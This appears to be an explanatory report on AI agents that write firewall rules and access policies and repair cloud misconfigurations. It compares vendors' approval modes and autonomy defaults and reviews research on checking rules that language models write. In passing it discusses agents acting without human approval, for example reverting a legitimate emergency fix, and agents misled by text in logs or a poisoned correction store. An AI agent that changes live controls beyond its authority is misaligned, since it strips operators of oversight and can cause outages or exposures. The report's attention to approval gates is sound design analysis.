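# Autonomous Cloud Security Agents: Delegating Policy Generation, Firewall Configuration and Remediation to AI

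## Cloud security controls and how changes to them are made

Cloud security agents are AI systems that investigate weaknesses in an organisation's cloud environment, write the rules that govern access to it, and propose or carry out repairs. The cloud means the servers, databases and storage that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google and sets up remotely through software. Because the setup is done in software, one wrong line in the settings can expose a customer database to the whole internet or lock every customer out. The settings that decide what is allowed are the organisation's security controls. Engineers were worrying about who may change them, and after what checks, well before language models arrived.

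### A small example system

An online shop might have three parts. A web server shows pages to customers and takes their orders. A database stores the orders. A reporting job, a program that starts at 2 a.m. every day, reads the day's orders from the database and writes a sales summary to a storage folder.

A firewall rule permits or denies traffic by source, destination, port and protocol. A port is a numbered entrance on a machine, and by convention each kind of service has its own: 443 for encrypted web traffic, 5432 for the common database PostgreSQL. On AWS the rules live in security groups, named sets of rules that engineers attach to machines. Each inbound rule gives a source, a port range and a protocol, AWS explains, and only traffic that some rule allows gets through. A new group lets nothing in and everything out, according to AWS's *WKLD.11*, a page of guidance on restricting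 network access, and the permitted source can be another security group as well as a range of addresses. The sample rules in AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases*, applied to the shop, come out roughly like this:

| Part of the shop | Who may connect to it | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Any address on the internet (written 0.0.0.0/0) | 80 and 443 |
| Database | Machines in the web server's group | 5432 |
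| Database | Machines in the reporting job's group | 5432 |
| Reporting job | Nobody | None |

The last row causes no problem because security groups are stateful. The job opens the connection, so the database's replies can reach it without a separate inbound rule.

Firewall rules control only network traffic. An access policy specifies which person or program may perform which action on which cloud resource. The reporting job's policy might let it fetch only its database password and write files to only one folder. This follows the principle of least privilege, which holds that a person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. If the policy gave the job access to every folder, the job would still produce the same sales summary each morning, so excess permissions can go unnoticed until an attacker takes over the job and gains them.

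The web server also needs a web application firewall, which inspects the content of each web request, because genuine orders and attacks both arrive on port 443 from anywhere in the world. According to AWS, the firewall's rules can check a request's headers and body, and can look for signs of SQL injection (text typed into a form that the database would run as a command) and cross-site scripting (code planted in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers). AWS says the operator can choose to allow a matching request, block it, only count it, or require the visitor to pass a test for being human. Counting lets the operator try out a rule before enforcing it and learn how many real customers it would have turned away.

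An engineer could enter all of these settings by hand in the provider's web pages. Many teams keep them in infrastructure as code instead: text files that describe the cloud resources and from which tools build them. In Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, the second row of the table looks like this:

```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "db_from_web" {
  security_group_id            = aws_security_group.database.id
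  referenced_security_group_id = aws_security_group.web.id
  from_port                    = 5432
  to_port                      = 5432
  ip_protocol                  = "tcp"
}
```

Colleagues can read and comment on such a file before it is applied, and its history records who changed what, but neither guarantees that the settings are right. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) scanned 812 open-source Terraform projects and found that the use of recommended security settings varied considerably by type of setting and cloud provider.

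Who makes the changes varies by organisation. Commonly, a network or platform team manages firewall rules, an identity or security team manages access policies, application security specialists tune the web application firewall, and developers write much of the infrastructure code. AWS advises customers to let only specific identities create or modify security groups. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it means a small fix can need approval from two or three teams.

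### Why findings outrun repairs

Suppose the engineer who added the reporting job was in a hurry and opened port 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 instead of adding the rule in the third row of the table. The job and everything else work, but anyone on the internet who finds the database can now try passwords against it. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a resource more exposed, or less usable, than its owner intends.

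Scanners find misconfigurations quickly by comparing settings with a list of known bad patterns and reporting each match as a finding. Some, such as the open-source tool Checkov, read the infrastructure files before release, and others inspect the live environment. They can cover thousands of resources with little effort, as often as the owner likes. Repair is harder to scale, and *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes it as still manual and error-prone. Misconfigurations are also common. The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026), written for the scanning company Intruder, reports overly permissive firewalls in 83% of AWS accounts, based on a year of data on 3,000 organisations across three providers.

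The best figure for how long findings stay open, from a source outside the scanning and remediation business, is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools data from almost a hundred contributors. The report examined the cloud accounts of third parties, the outside firms that organisations rely on for services and software. These firms took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings on weak passwords and permission misconfigurations. They resolved half of the findings on missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) within a month, though only 23% of the firms fixed all of them. The eight-month figure therefore applies to suppliers' accounts, and to passwords and permissions more than firewall rules.

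Vendors' figures for repair times vary widely. Tamnoon (2026), a company that sells remediation (changes that remove known weaknesses), says that 53% of this year's detections in its data were still open at the end of May and that critical alerts took 150 days on average to close. Andrew's times are far shorter, at 7 to 16 days for smaller organisations, a peak of 35 days for those with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, and around 10 days for the largest. Tamnoon's open share includes alerts that were only weeks old in May, which raises it, and the companies in its data may have had worse backlogs than most. However, any average over completed repairs leaves out findings that nobody ever repairs, so it can understate delays. An organisation therefore needs its own measurements to know its delay.

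The edit itself probably takes little time. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI-written repairs to Terraform files, cites earlier work on 360 bugs in infrastructure code, 27% of them misconfigurations, in which the fixes averaged eight changed lines. Tamnoon attributes delays to the need to coordinate with owners, suppliers and compliance staff and to make changes within permitted hours. It also blames a fear, caused by past failures, of touching production systems (those that serve real customers). In its interviews with security teams, Tamnoon heard that working out who owns a resource can alone stall a repair for days or weeks. The company sells a product based on this diagnosis, but the shop example makes it easy to believe. The security team sees an open database port, but the finding doesn't show who opened it or what depends on it. The engineer who opened it has since moved to another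 team, and the manager who reads the sales summary every morning doesn't know that it depends on the port.

### Fixed rules: a known finding, a known action

Automated repair is older than language models. It usually pairs a finding that engineers expect with an action they have written in advance. In AWS Config, a service that checks settings against rules, customers attach an automation document, which is a script of predefined steps, to a rule. In one AWS example, a rule named restricted-ssh flags security groups that expose remote login to the public, and the attached script disables public access for the flagged group. The script's main input is the group's identifier. If the group still fails the rule afterwards, the service can run the same script again, for example five times in 300 seconds, as AWS's *Setting Up Auto Remediation for Amazon Config* explains.

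The advantages of this arrangement are that the script takes the same steps every time and that an engineer can read all of it beforehand, run it on a copy of the system, and give it permission for only its few actions. AWS also offers a packaged collection of such repairs, Automated Security Response, which people can start by hand or leave to run automatically. AWS recommends the automatic mode only after careful testing outside production, and lets customers switch it on one repair at a time. AWS's *Automate critical and the most frequently executed playbooks* suggests, as a rule of thumb, automating tasks in which people are "only doing and not thinking".

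A task that seems mechanical can sometimes require judgment. According to AWS, one ready-made script removes every inbound rule in a security group that allows traffic from all source addresses. Running it on the shop database's group would close the dangerous opening, but running it on the web server's group would delete the rules for ports 80 and 443 and take the shop offline, because the script matches the same pattern in both places. Even the database repair would cause that night's summary to fail, because the reporting job has been connecting through the bad rule and has no proper rule of its own.

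One remedy is to write down the missing context. In a design that AWS published, engineers tag each security group with the ports that may stay open to the internet, such as 80 and 443. This works as long as someone keeps the tags accurate, but Tamnoon's interviewees said inconsistent tagging was one reason they could not find a resource's owner. Scripts also fail on small variations. For one error message, AWS explains that the open ports must match the patterns in the script's documentation and that customers need a custom script for other ports.

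Such experiences made organisations wary of automated repair. In *The Road to Autonomous Cloud Security Remediation*, Schwartz (2023) recalls that it was briefly popular, until organisations learned that untested changes to production can break applications. Most preferred to accept the risk of a breach. He says banks kept cash machines on Windows XP, despite its known vulnerabilities, because they thought an outage was the greater danger. Schwartz co-founded Dazz, which sold remediation, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the idea's failure.

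### What a cloud security agent adds

A cloud security agent is an AI system with a language model and tools that investigates, proposes or makes changes to security controls in a cloud environment. Unlike a fixed rule, it can investigate. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent built on a language model as a system that plans, calls tools, acts on its environment, observes the result and adapts what it does next. The survey divides this work into a loop of eight stages: taking in the task, retrieving information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, executing it, observing the outcome and reflecting on the output. Simple agents skip some of these stages.

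An agent with the right tools could work out a fix for the finding on port 5432 even if no engineer had foreseen this particular case. It could pull the database's connection logs and find two regular clients, the web server and an unknown one that connects at 2 a.m. every night. It could then search the infrastructure files, trace the unknown client to the reporting job, and propose adding the missing rule and removing the open one.

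Agents are less predictable than scripts. Nobody can read an agent's steps in advance, and the same finding may lead to a different proposal the next time. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate logs, for example because a month of traffic can miss a job that runs once a quarter.

Shahriar and colleagues classify systems by how much authority their designers give them to act, from only recommending actions to carrying them out end to end with little or no human involvement. They note that two systems with different levels of authority may run on the same model. They also found that defensive agents often have to wait for human approval.

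Some systems combine agents with fixed rules. AWS (2026) announced that, since August 2026, customers of Automated Security Response can have an AI assistant draft new repairs for it. General-purpose coding agents also already edit infrastructure files in some volume. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) matched 6,688 Terraform pull requests by agents with pull requests by people in the same 2,765 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed edit that others can review before it is added to the shared files.

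### The path of a change

A careful change to a security control goes through much the same steps whoever drafts it. Schwartz's outline for AI-assisted repair includes most of them: finding the root cause, fixing the problem there, building and testing, scanning again, and asking the right engineer. The full sequence for the shop's open database port follows.

1. Finding or request. The scanner reports that port 5432 accepts connections from every address. A change can just as well begin with a person who wants something, as when the reporting job's developers first asked for access to the database.
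2. Draft. An engineer or an agent edits the Terraform files, deleting the open rule and adding one for the reporting job's group. The edit belongs in the files because, if someone deleted the rule by hand in the live environment, the next Terraform run would put it back.
3. Check. Software tests the draft: whether the file is valid, whether the finding has gone, whether a new one has appeared. For some controls formal verification is possible, a proof that the configuration has a stated property for every possible request or packet.
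4. Approval. The change stops at an approval gate until an authorised person accepts it. For the shop that might be the database's owner, who needs to know the blast radius, the set of systems and users that a wrong change can harm.
5. Release. Terraform applies the change. In a gradual release it would reach a small part of the environment first and spread only while health measurements stayed good. A single database leaves little to divide, but the team can still add the new rule on Monday and delete the old one on Wednesday.
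6. Monitoring. The team watches for failed connections. Customers' orders test the web server's access within minutes, while the reporting job's access gets its first real test at two in the morning.
7. Rollback. If the summary fails, the team can return to the earlier state, either by restoring the saved settings or by a further change that offsets the first. Restoring the old rule brings the report back, and it also opens the database to the internet again.

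## What the agents do, and how much authority each duty needs

An agent can take over one step of that sequence or nearly all of it. One team might let its agent only explain why port 5432 is open, while another might let its agent close the port at night and report it in the morning. These agents differ in authority, which is what an agent can change before a person has to act.

The table lists six duties in order of the authority they need. An agent lower in the table usually reads everything that the agents above it read.

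| Duty | What the agent reads | What it produces | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about existing rules | Firewall rules and access policies | An explanation | Someone relies on a false answer |
| Investigating alerts | Also logs, code and old tickets | A diagnosis with evidence | Staff chase the wrong cause, or dismiss a real attack |
| Recommending a change | Also traffic history and the organisation's standards | A proposal | An administrator makes a bad change by hand |
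| Preparing it across devices | Also each device's settings and naming conventions | Drafts ready for release | One approval can release the same mistake in several places |
| Applying it after approval | Also the live state at the time of the change | A changed system | An outage or an exposure, if the reviewer misses the error |
| Applying it alone | The same | A changed system and a report | An outage or an exposure before anyone has looked |

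The first three duties need only permission to read. Preparing a change needs permission to write, but only to a holding place such as a plan or a pull request. The last two both change live controls, so an agent that waits for approval may hold the same permissions as one that doesn't, and differ only in having an approval gate.

### Answering questions and investigating alerts

FireMon, which sells firewall management software, announced three agents in October 2026. The one with the least authority answers questions. According to Help Net Security's *FireMon Agentic AI helps teams investigate access and prepare policy changes*, an engineer can ask which rules allow access to a service, and the agent writes the query, runs it on the policy records and explains the result. If such an agent overlooked a rule and described the shop's database as closed, the security team would believe it and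 leave the port open.

Investigation needs wider read access. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, has a Blue Agent that investigates signs of a break-in, as its co-founder Yinon Costica explains in ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026). Google's own triage agent, which sorts and investigates alerts, handled more than five million in 2025, and Google says an analysis that used to take 30 minutes now takes 60 seconds. The AWS DevOps Agent investigates outages and other incidents, finds a likely cause and writes a plan for dealing with it. AWS says customers and partners who tried it early reported investigations up to 80% faster. These speed figures come from the vendors and don't show whether the agents' findings were correct.

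*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the engineers who run Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, let an agent investigate their alarms. It is an operations agent, but the work resembles a security investigation. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling midway. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the agent had put a diagnosis on the ticket. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the evidence and decided what to do.

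The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. It logs every step and links each claim it posts to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the claim without repeating the investigation. When a judgment is unclear, the system asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if they disagree.

Somarouthu counts 96.9% of the agent's tool calls as reads. A tool call is one request to outside software, such as a log search. He describes the reads as safe and reversible and says the team can put gates on the rest.

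That percentage counts all calls equally, but some can do more harm than others. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls while dealing with the shop's open port. Ninety-seven fetch logs, rules and files. The other three comment on the ticket, add a rule for the reporting job and delete the open rule. If a log search covers the wrong week, the agent can run it again. But if the agent deletes the web server's rule by mistake, orders stop, no matter how many harmless reads it made first.

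Reading has risks, since an agent can leak a password it fetches or be misled by text in a log. But most reading errors cause harm later, when a write or a human decision relies on them.

What an agent writes can matter even when it never changes a production setting. The Kiro agent stores engineers' corrections and loads them into every later session. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline that captures them once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad entry in such a store can distort many investigations before anyone traces the cause. His admission is more useful than the success at 2:33, because his team makes and sells the tool the agent runs on, which gives him an interest in a favorable account.

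Some agents in this group do more than read, but they don't change security controls. Wiz's Red Agent looks for exposures from the outside, as an attacker would. AWS Security Agent runs penetration tests, authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Channy (2026), writing on AWS's news blog, lists penetration testing as generally available, with code review and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a design) still in preview. A test attack reaches running software, so a mistake can disrupt a service or hit the wrong target. The decision to permit such tests should therefore be separate from decisions about the six duties.

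### Recommending and preparing changes

Product names are a poor guide to how much authority an agent has. Cato Networks, which sells network security as a cloud service, has a feature called Autonomous Policies that only recommends changes. *Understanding Cato Autonomous Policies* describes an agent that compares firewall rules with real traffic and suggests what to tighten or delete. In one of the company's examples, the agent flagged a rule that opened an application to every site although only two departments used it, and the IT team narrowed the rule. In another, the agent flagged a rule with "test" in its name that exposed a server to the internet, and an administrator removed it.

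An error at this level has no effect until someone acts on it, but good and bad recommendations can look alike. Cato gives deleting an unused rule as a typical suggestion, but a rule for a backup connection also looks unused most of the time. The agent can show how much traffic a rule matched, but someone still has to know what the rule is for.

FireMon's other two agents work from access requirements, such as an application's need for encrypted web access to a reporting service. The Network Designer Agent recommends firewall changes to meet the requirement. The Policy Change Designer Agent goes further by finding the devices and policies involved, filling in details such as rule names, and drafting the changes for all of them. If several valid rules would satisfy a request, the agent pauses so that an engineer can choose. It saves nothing until the engineer accepts the draft, and accepting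 it places it in FireMon's change workflow but doesn't send anything to a firewall.

Customers can also connect outside agents to that workflow through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Help Net Security reports that authorised outside workflows can turn recommendations into staged changes and save them. Those changes have not yet reached the firewalls, but how much a person has seen by then depends on the customer's own agent.

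Cisco's agents also produce only drafts. In Cisco's *AgenticOps for security management*, a policy agent turns a plain-language request into firewall policy for review. In Cisco's example, a hospital asks that only doctors be able to reach its patient records and that every attempt be logged. Cisco also advertises simulation of changes against real traffic before release. This would catch a draft that blocks doctors who already use the system, but it would be less help if the draft blocks a new doctor who has no traffic yet.

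For code, the draft is a pull request. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, announced an Application Security Agent that finds a weakness, writes the patch and opens a pull request that is ready to merge. A person can then merge the patch into the shared files with one click. If the repository merges changes automatically once the tests pass, even that click may not be needed, and an agent permitted only to prepare changes can in practice change production.

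AWS launched a security product called Continuum on 17 June 2026, according to *AWS Summit NYC 2026* (2026). The Executive Brief's *AWS turns agentic DevOps into continuous security and outage prevention* reports that Continuum is expected to suggest fixes, including network changes and code patches, and that AWS will rename the components of its Security Agent as part of Continuum.

### Applying changes

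Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps with site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. *Run modes*, part of its documentation, defines one mode in which the agent proposes changes and another in which it makes them itself. In Review mode, the agent might find that a web application is slow because it has run short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and then reports what it did. In either mode, it can read whatever its permissions allow without asking for consent.

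Permissions are a separate setting that determines which resources the agent can reach. If the agent lacks permission for an action, it asks for temporary access to act on a user's behalf, even in Autonomous mode. A team can therefore prevent an agent from acting alone in any mode by giving it no standing write permission. An agent with that permission also stops in Review mode, but only the mode prevents it from acting alone, and an administrator can change the mode in the settings.

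Palo Alto Networks goes furthest towards agents that act alone. In *Why the Future of Cloud Security Is Agentic* (February 2026), the company announced a Cloud Posture Security Agent that immediately reverts configuration drift (differences between the live settings and the approved ones) in production. A Runtime Security Agent would stop malicious programs within milliseconds. The company said both were coming to its Cortex Cloud product. Customers would decide which actions run alone and which need an analyst's approval, using controls backed by a system called Cortex AgentiX.

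An agent that reverts drift immediately can undo a legitimate emergency fix. If the shop stops taking orders at 3 a.m., an engineer might add a firewall rule by hand to get it running again. The live settings would then differ from the files, just as they would if an intruder had added the rule, and an agent that reverted the change would take the shop offline a second time. Palo Alto Networks writes that agents must tell an attacker from an authorised user making routine changes, and that without this knowledge autonomous action "creates as much risk as it mitigates". The company says its agents get that knowledge from identity data and follow procedures drawn from more than 1.2 billion past responses. Those procedures resemble the fixed rules of older automation, except that a model chooses which one to run.

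Speed is the main argument for letting agents act alone. Palo Alto Networks says some attacks now take 25 minutes. Francis deSouza of Google said at its 2026 conference that attackers used to take eight hours to hand a break-in over to a second group and now take 22 seconds. Both companies sell defences against these attacks, but if either figure is roughly right, an hour's wait for approval is too long to stop a program that is encrypting files. The argument is weaker for misconfigurations, because much of the delay is spent finding out who owns a resource and what depends on it. An agent that acts alone saves that time by skipping these checks, but an agent that only prepares the change could help to carry them out.

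Two other companies leave it unclear how far their agents go. Google's agents analyse alerts and present mitigations for human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*. The same article relays Google's claim that automated hunts "isolate threats in real time". If that means cutting a machine off from the network, it is a change made without approval, but it may only mean locating the threat. Tufin, a competitor of FireMon, introduced four agents in March 2026, and Help Net Security's *Tufin introduces AI agents to take on network security work* lists their duties:

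- The compliance agent checks network access against requirements, flags violations and "initiates remediation".
- The security posture agent ranks weaknesses by how exposed they are.
- The application deployment agent works out what connections an application needs, checks them against policy and helps to deploy them.
- The recertification agent finds the owner of each rule and asks whether it should stay.

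Initiating remediation could mean opening a ticket or rewriting a firewall rule. Tufin promises human-defined policies and oversight for all four duties, but either action could fit that promise. A buyer should ask for a demonstration on a test firewall to see which one the agent takes.

Costica describes Wiz's Green Agent as automating triage of the risks that the Red Agent finds, while Help Net Security reports that teams can use it with Google's code-repair tool CodeMender to fix exploitable weaknesses. The Red Agent can itself call the Green Agent. If the last agent in such a chain could change a live control without approval, the read-only limits on the others would offer little protection.

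### Which products act alone by default

Most customers leave many settings as they find them, so the default often decides how much authority an agent really has.

| Product | Furthest duty its maker describes | Default | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato's Autonomous Policies | Recommending | An administrator applies each change | Support document |
| FireMon's agents | Preparing | AI features are off | Announcement |
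| Cisco's AgenticOps | Preparing | A person approves | Product page |
| Google's response agents | Presenting mitigations | A person approves | Announcement |
| Tufin's compliance agent | "Initiates remediation" | Not given | Announcement |
| Palo Alto Networks' Cortex agents | Applying alone | Not given; the customer sets it for each action | Announcement |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Applying alone | Approval for incidents; none for scheduled tasks, but a global limit applies | Technical documentation |

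Only Microsoft documents a default that lets an agent act alone, and its documentation is confusing. Scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, but a global setting caps every task and starts at Review, so a new agent should still ask before it changes anything. Microsoft also says that most teams leave the cap at Review and switch selected triggers to Autonomous, but according to its own table, that combination isn't possible. In another edition of Microsoft's *Run modes*, incident response plans also start in Autonomous mode. A team that uses the product should check its settings and try a harmless change before relying on either version.

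Microsoft's advice is more cautious than some of its defaults. It recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then automating the kinds that the team consistently approves. That is a sensible start for routine restarts, but a month is short for firewall rules because a quarterly job may not have run in that time. Consistent approval also doesn't show how carefully people checked the proposals.

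Marketing tends to overstate the agents' independence. AWS announced its Security Agent and DevOps Agent as systems that "run persistently for hours or days without constant human oversight". Elsewhere, AWS says the DevOps Agent's investigations end in a mitigation plan, and it pairs the agent with Kiro to turn the plan into a fix. An agent can work alone for days without the authority to change anything. Costica says Wiz's goal for the year is to automate all the security processes it knows, but that ambition is little evidence of what the agents are allowed to do today.

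### How much research systems involve people

People play a much smaller part in published research. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. It found a human in the loop in 5% of the systems and a human on the loop in 8%.

With a human in the loop, the agent stops at certain points until a person acts, for example by running a command, answering a question or approving an uncertain step. With a human on the loop, it mostly works by itself while a person monitors it and can review or approve the broad results. For the shop's database, a person in the loop would have to accept the new rules before the port closed, while a person on the loop might see on a screen that the port had closed and reopen it if the sales summary failed. Palo Alto Networks uses "in the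 loop" for actions in its product that need approval and "on the loop" for supervision in general.

The categories overlap. Nie and colleagues count PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant, under both headings because its user watches the overall plan and also runs the commands. Their figures of 5% and 8% match the papers they name, but their figure of 95% for fully autonomous systems is harder to rely on because their text names only 44 such papers.

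The result partly reflects the sample. The survey searched for subjects such as vulnerability detection, penetration testing and malware, but not for firewalls, access policies or cloud settings. Only 9% of the systems used tools for cloud platforms or infrastructure code. Many of the systems ran on benchmarks, where a wrong action breaks a test machine and there is no owner to ask.

So the survey doesn't show how many companies let agents act alone, but it does show a gap in the evidence. Most of the products above rely on a person to approve changes, while most of the research tests agents without one, so a good score in a paper doesn't show how well an agent and a reviewer work together. Only 13% of the systems had a built-in layer to restrict, filter or audit what the agent did. Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet bounded their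 authority or made their behaviour auditable.

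## Writing and translating firewall rules

Most firewall rules fit on one line, and a language model can usually write that line. The difficulty is fitting it into a list that may already hold hundreds of others, on a device that may treat the same settings differently from the device next to it. The shop's security groups avoid some of this difficulty because they contain only permits, while many other firewalls use an ordered list that mixes permits and denies.

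### The first matching rule decides

A firewall with an ordered list compares each packet with the rules from the top down and applies only the first rule that matches. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) formally define the rule that handles a packet r in a list S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ as the leftmost S for which matches(r, S) is true. They study access control lists (ACLs), the ordered lists that routers use. An ACL has an unwritten deny at the end, so it blocks any packet that matches none of its rules.

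Suppose the shop ran in its own data centre behind such a list:

| Position | Action | Source | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Permit | 10.1.1.10 (web server) | 10.1.3.30 (database) | 5432 |
| 20 | Deny | Any internal address | 10.1.3.30 (database) | Any |
| 30 | Permit | Any internal address | Any internal address | Any |

The deny at position 20 keeps laptops and test machines from reaching the database, which the permit at 30 would otherwise allow. An agent now writes a permit for the reporting job, from 10.1.2.20 to 10.1.3.30 on port 5432. If the agent adds it at the bottom, at position 40, the deny at 20 still matches the job's packets first. The 2 a.m. summary then fails, even though the file is valid and a search for the job's address finds a permit. The same line works at position 15 because the firewall checks it before the deny.

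One kind of packet tells the two placements apart:

```
source 10.1.2.20   destination 10.1.3.30   protocol TCP   destination port 5432
```

The firewall drops this packet if the new rule is at 40 and delivers it if the rule is at 15. If any of the four values changes, both versions of the list give the same result, so an engineer needs to test only this packet to find out which version is right.

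Such overlaps are common. Mondal and colleagues count two ACL rules as conflicting when some packet matches both and the rules would treat it differently. They examined 237 ACLs in a large cloud provider's network and found that 69 had at least one overlap and 48 had more than 20. One ACL, which handled traffic from outside, had over 100 overlapping pairs. On a university campus with 11,088 ACLs, 37.7% contained a conflict. The share falls to about 18.6% without pairs in which one rule matches only a subset of the packets the other matches. Many of those pairs are probably deliberate, with a narrow exception placed above a broad rule. The shop's permit and deny are such a pair, but the exception has no effect if someone puts it below the broad rule.

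### From a request to a structured rule

Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, describe a prototype that turns a plain-language request into commands for a Palo Alto Networks firewall. The language model never writes the commands. It writes an intermediate representation, a vendor-neutral, structured form of the rule, and ordinary software compiles that into the device's own format. One of their test requests, which asks for a web server to reach a database on port 5432 during business hours, could almost have come from the shop. A request for the reporting job would go through these steps:

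1. Request. An engineer types "let the reporting job read the orders database" and supplies a file that lists the network's named machines, services and zones. A zone is a named part of the network, such as the guest Wi-Fi.
2. Names. The model matches "reporting job" and "orders database" to entries in the file.
3. Structured rule. A second call to the model fills in a fixed set of fields. The system restricts the model's output so that it can produce only data that fits the schema, the definition of which fields exist and what they may contain.
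4. Checks. Two programs look for problems such as impossible port numbers, empty source lists and missing zones, and issue warnings. A safety gate then stops any rule that permits every source to reach every destination, or that lacks a zone, a source, a destination or a protocol.
5. Compiler. Software without a language model converts the rule into device commands, or reports which field it couldn't convert.
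6. Test. Batfish, an open-source tool that builds a model of a network from its configuration files, checks that the commands are readable and that every name in them exists.

After step 3 the rule might look like this, slightly simplified:

```
{
  "action": "allow",          "protocol": "tcp",
  "source": "reporting-job",  "source_zone": "batch",
  "destination": "orders-db", "destination_zone": "data",
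  "port": 5432,               "priority": 15,
  "logging": true,            "schedule": null
}
```

And after step 5, roughly like this:

```
set rulebase security rules reporting-db from batch to data
  source reporting-job destination orders-db
  application any service tcp-5432 action allow
```

The structured form is easier to check. A program can read the port from a labelled field and compare it with the request, and a missing zone leaves an empty field. The compiler gives the same commands for the same rule every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly once and correct a bad template in one place. If the model wrote the commands itself, each one would need its own check, because a firewall will accept a well-formed command that does the wrong thing. The structured form has these advantages even when a model writes device syntax correctly. Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4 write Cisco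 commands directly, and it made no errors in their small test.

Taghiyev and Aslanbayli report that about 85% of their hand-written test cases passed. A case passed only if both the structured rule and the commands matched the expected answer exactly, so the test may have failed some rules that would have worked. They attribute the failures mostly to ambiguous requests and unusual cases in the device's syntax.

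Their checks are weaker than they may appear from the list above, because only the safety gate can stop a rule. The hurried engineer's original mistake, a rule that lets every address on the internet reach the database on port 5432, would pass the gate's stated conditions because it names a specific destination. The Batfish test wouldn't catch it either, since the prototype doesn't yet check whether a given packet can get through. For the same reason, a permit in the wrong position would pass every step. The structured rule has a priority field, but the engineer's request didn't mention priority, so the model has to guess the value.

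*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) measures how much a syntax checker improves network configurations written by a model. The researchers asked network operators at a large supplier how they would phrase common tasks on a small data-centre network, then ran 13 of the requests through GPT-4o three times each. The model wrote its changes in YANG, a standard format for describing device settings, and the checker sent errors back for up to five more attempts. Without the checker, 33.33% of the outputs had valid syntax. With its feedback, the model corrected 87.5% of the errors, and 76.92% of the verified outputs were ready to deploy.

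The study's table of results gives that last figure as the accuracy of the whole system rather than of the verified outputs alone. The table is probably right, because 30 of the 39 outputs is 76.92%. Accuracy also depended heavily on information about the network. With the syntax checker but no information about the network's current state, the system got nothing right. It reached 46.15% when given the state as raw configuration files, and 76.92% only when the model first described those files in ordinary language. The remaining errors included missing deny rules, which a syntax checker can't detect because a list without them is still valid.

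### Asking about one packet

Some requests have two reasonable readings, and a better model won't always help. *Trust, But Verify* (Soares, Franco and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI tools by requesting a program that "blocks pings between even hosts and odd hosts". Three did not produce what the researchers meant. The researchers blamed an error in translation from Portuguese ("and" where they meant "with"), and the tools' results improved once the wording was corrected.

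Requests for firewall rules often leave unclear where the new rule should go in the rule order. An engineer who asks for access for a reporting job knows what the job needs but may never have seen the deny rule at position 20 that conflicts with the request. The request alone doesn't establish whether the new permit rule should override that deny rule, which somebody may have added for a good reason.

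Mondal and colleagues built a prototype, Clarify, that separates writing a rule from placing it in the existing list. The user describes the new rule without reference to the list. GPT-4 then writes the rule in Cisco's syntax, along with a short structured specification of what it should do. Batfish verifies that the two agree, but GPT-4 may have misread the request both times, so the user also reads the specification. Clarify then compares the lists that result from different placements, finds an input for which the outcomes differ, and shows the user that input with each outcome.

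For the shop, the question would be whether the firewall should permit a packet from 10.1.2.20 to 10.1.3.30 on TCP port 5432. The engineer can answer this without knowing anything about rule order.

To place a new rule, the method collects the existing rules that overlap with it and asks the engineer whether it should override the middle one. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 others needs about seven questions. The search assumes that one position will satisfy the engineer. If the engineer wants the new rule to override the rule at position 10 but give way to the one at position 20, no position works, and someone will have to narrow or split the new rule.

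This idea is promising but has had little testing so far, and Mondal and colleagues call their own work a toy demonstration. They used Clarify to build 14 route maps (ordered rules that decide which routes a router accepts or passes on) for three routers in an invented network, which took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. Clarify can place a rule only at the top or the bottom, and inserting rules into ACLs is still future work. But showing the user a packet would be just as useful when a person writes the rule, and a team could do that without the software.

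### Translating between vendors

Many organisations run firewalls from several vendors. With an intermediate representation, each vendor's device needs only its own compiler, although Taghiyev and Aslanbayli have written only one so far. Even a good compiler has to handle features that one device has and another lacks.

Zones are a common example. A rule on one firewall might permit any source in the "office" zone to reach the database. A security group has no zones, so the translator must replace "office" with the right address range or group. If it drops the zone instead, the rule permits any source and opens the database to the internet.

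Errors with named objects can be harder to notice. The name "reporting-job" may stand for 10.1.2.20 on one device and for last year's address on another. If a rule contains the current address instead of the name, it will apply to whichever machine gets that address next. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli warn that an outdated catalogue of names produces valid rules with the wrong target.

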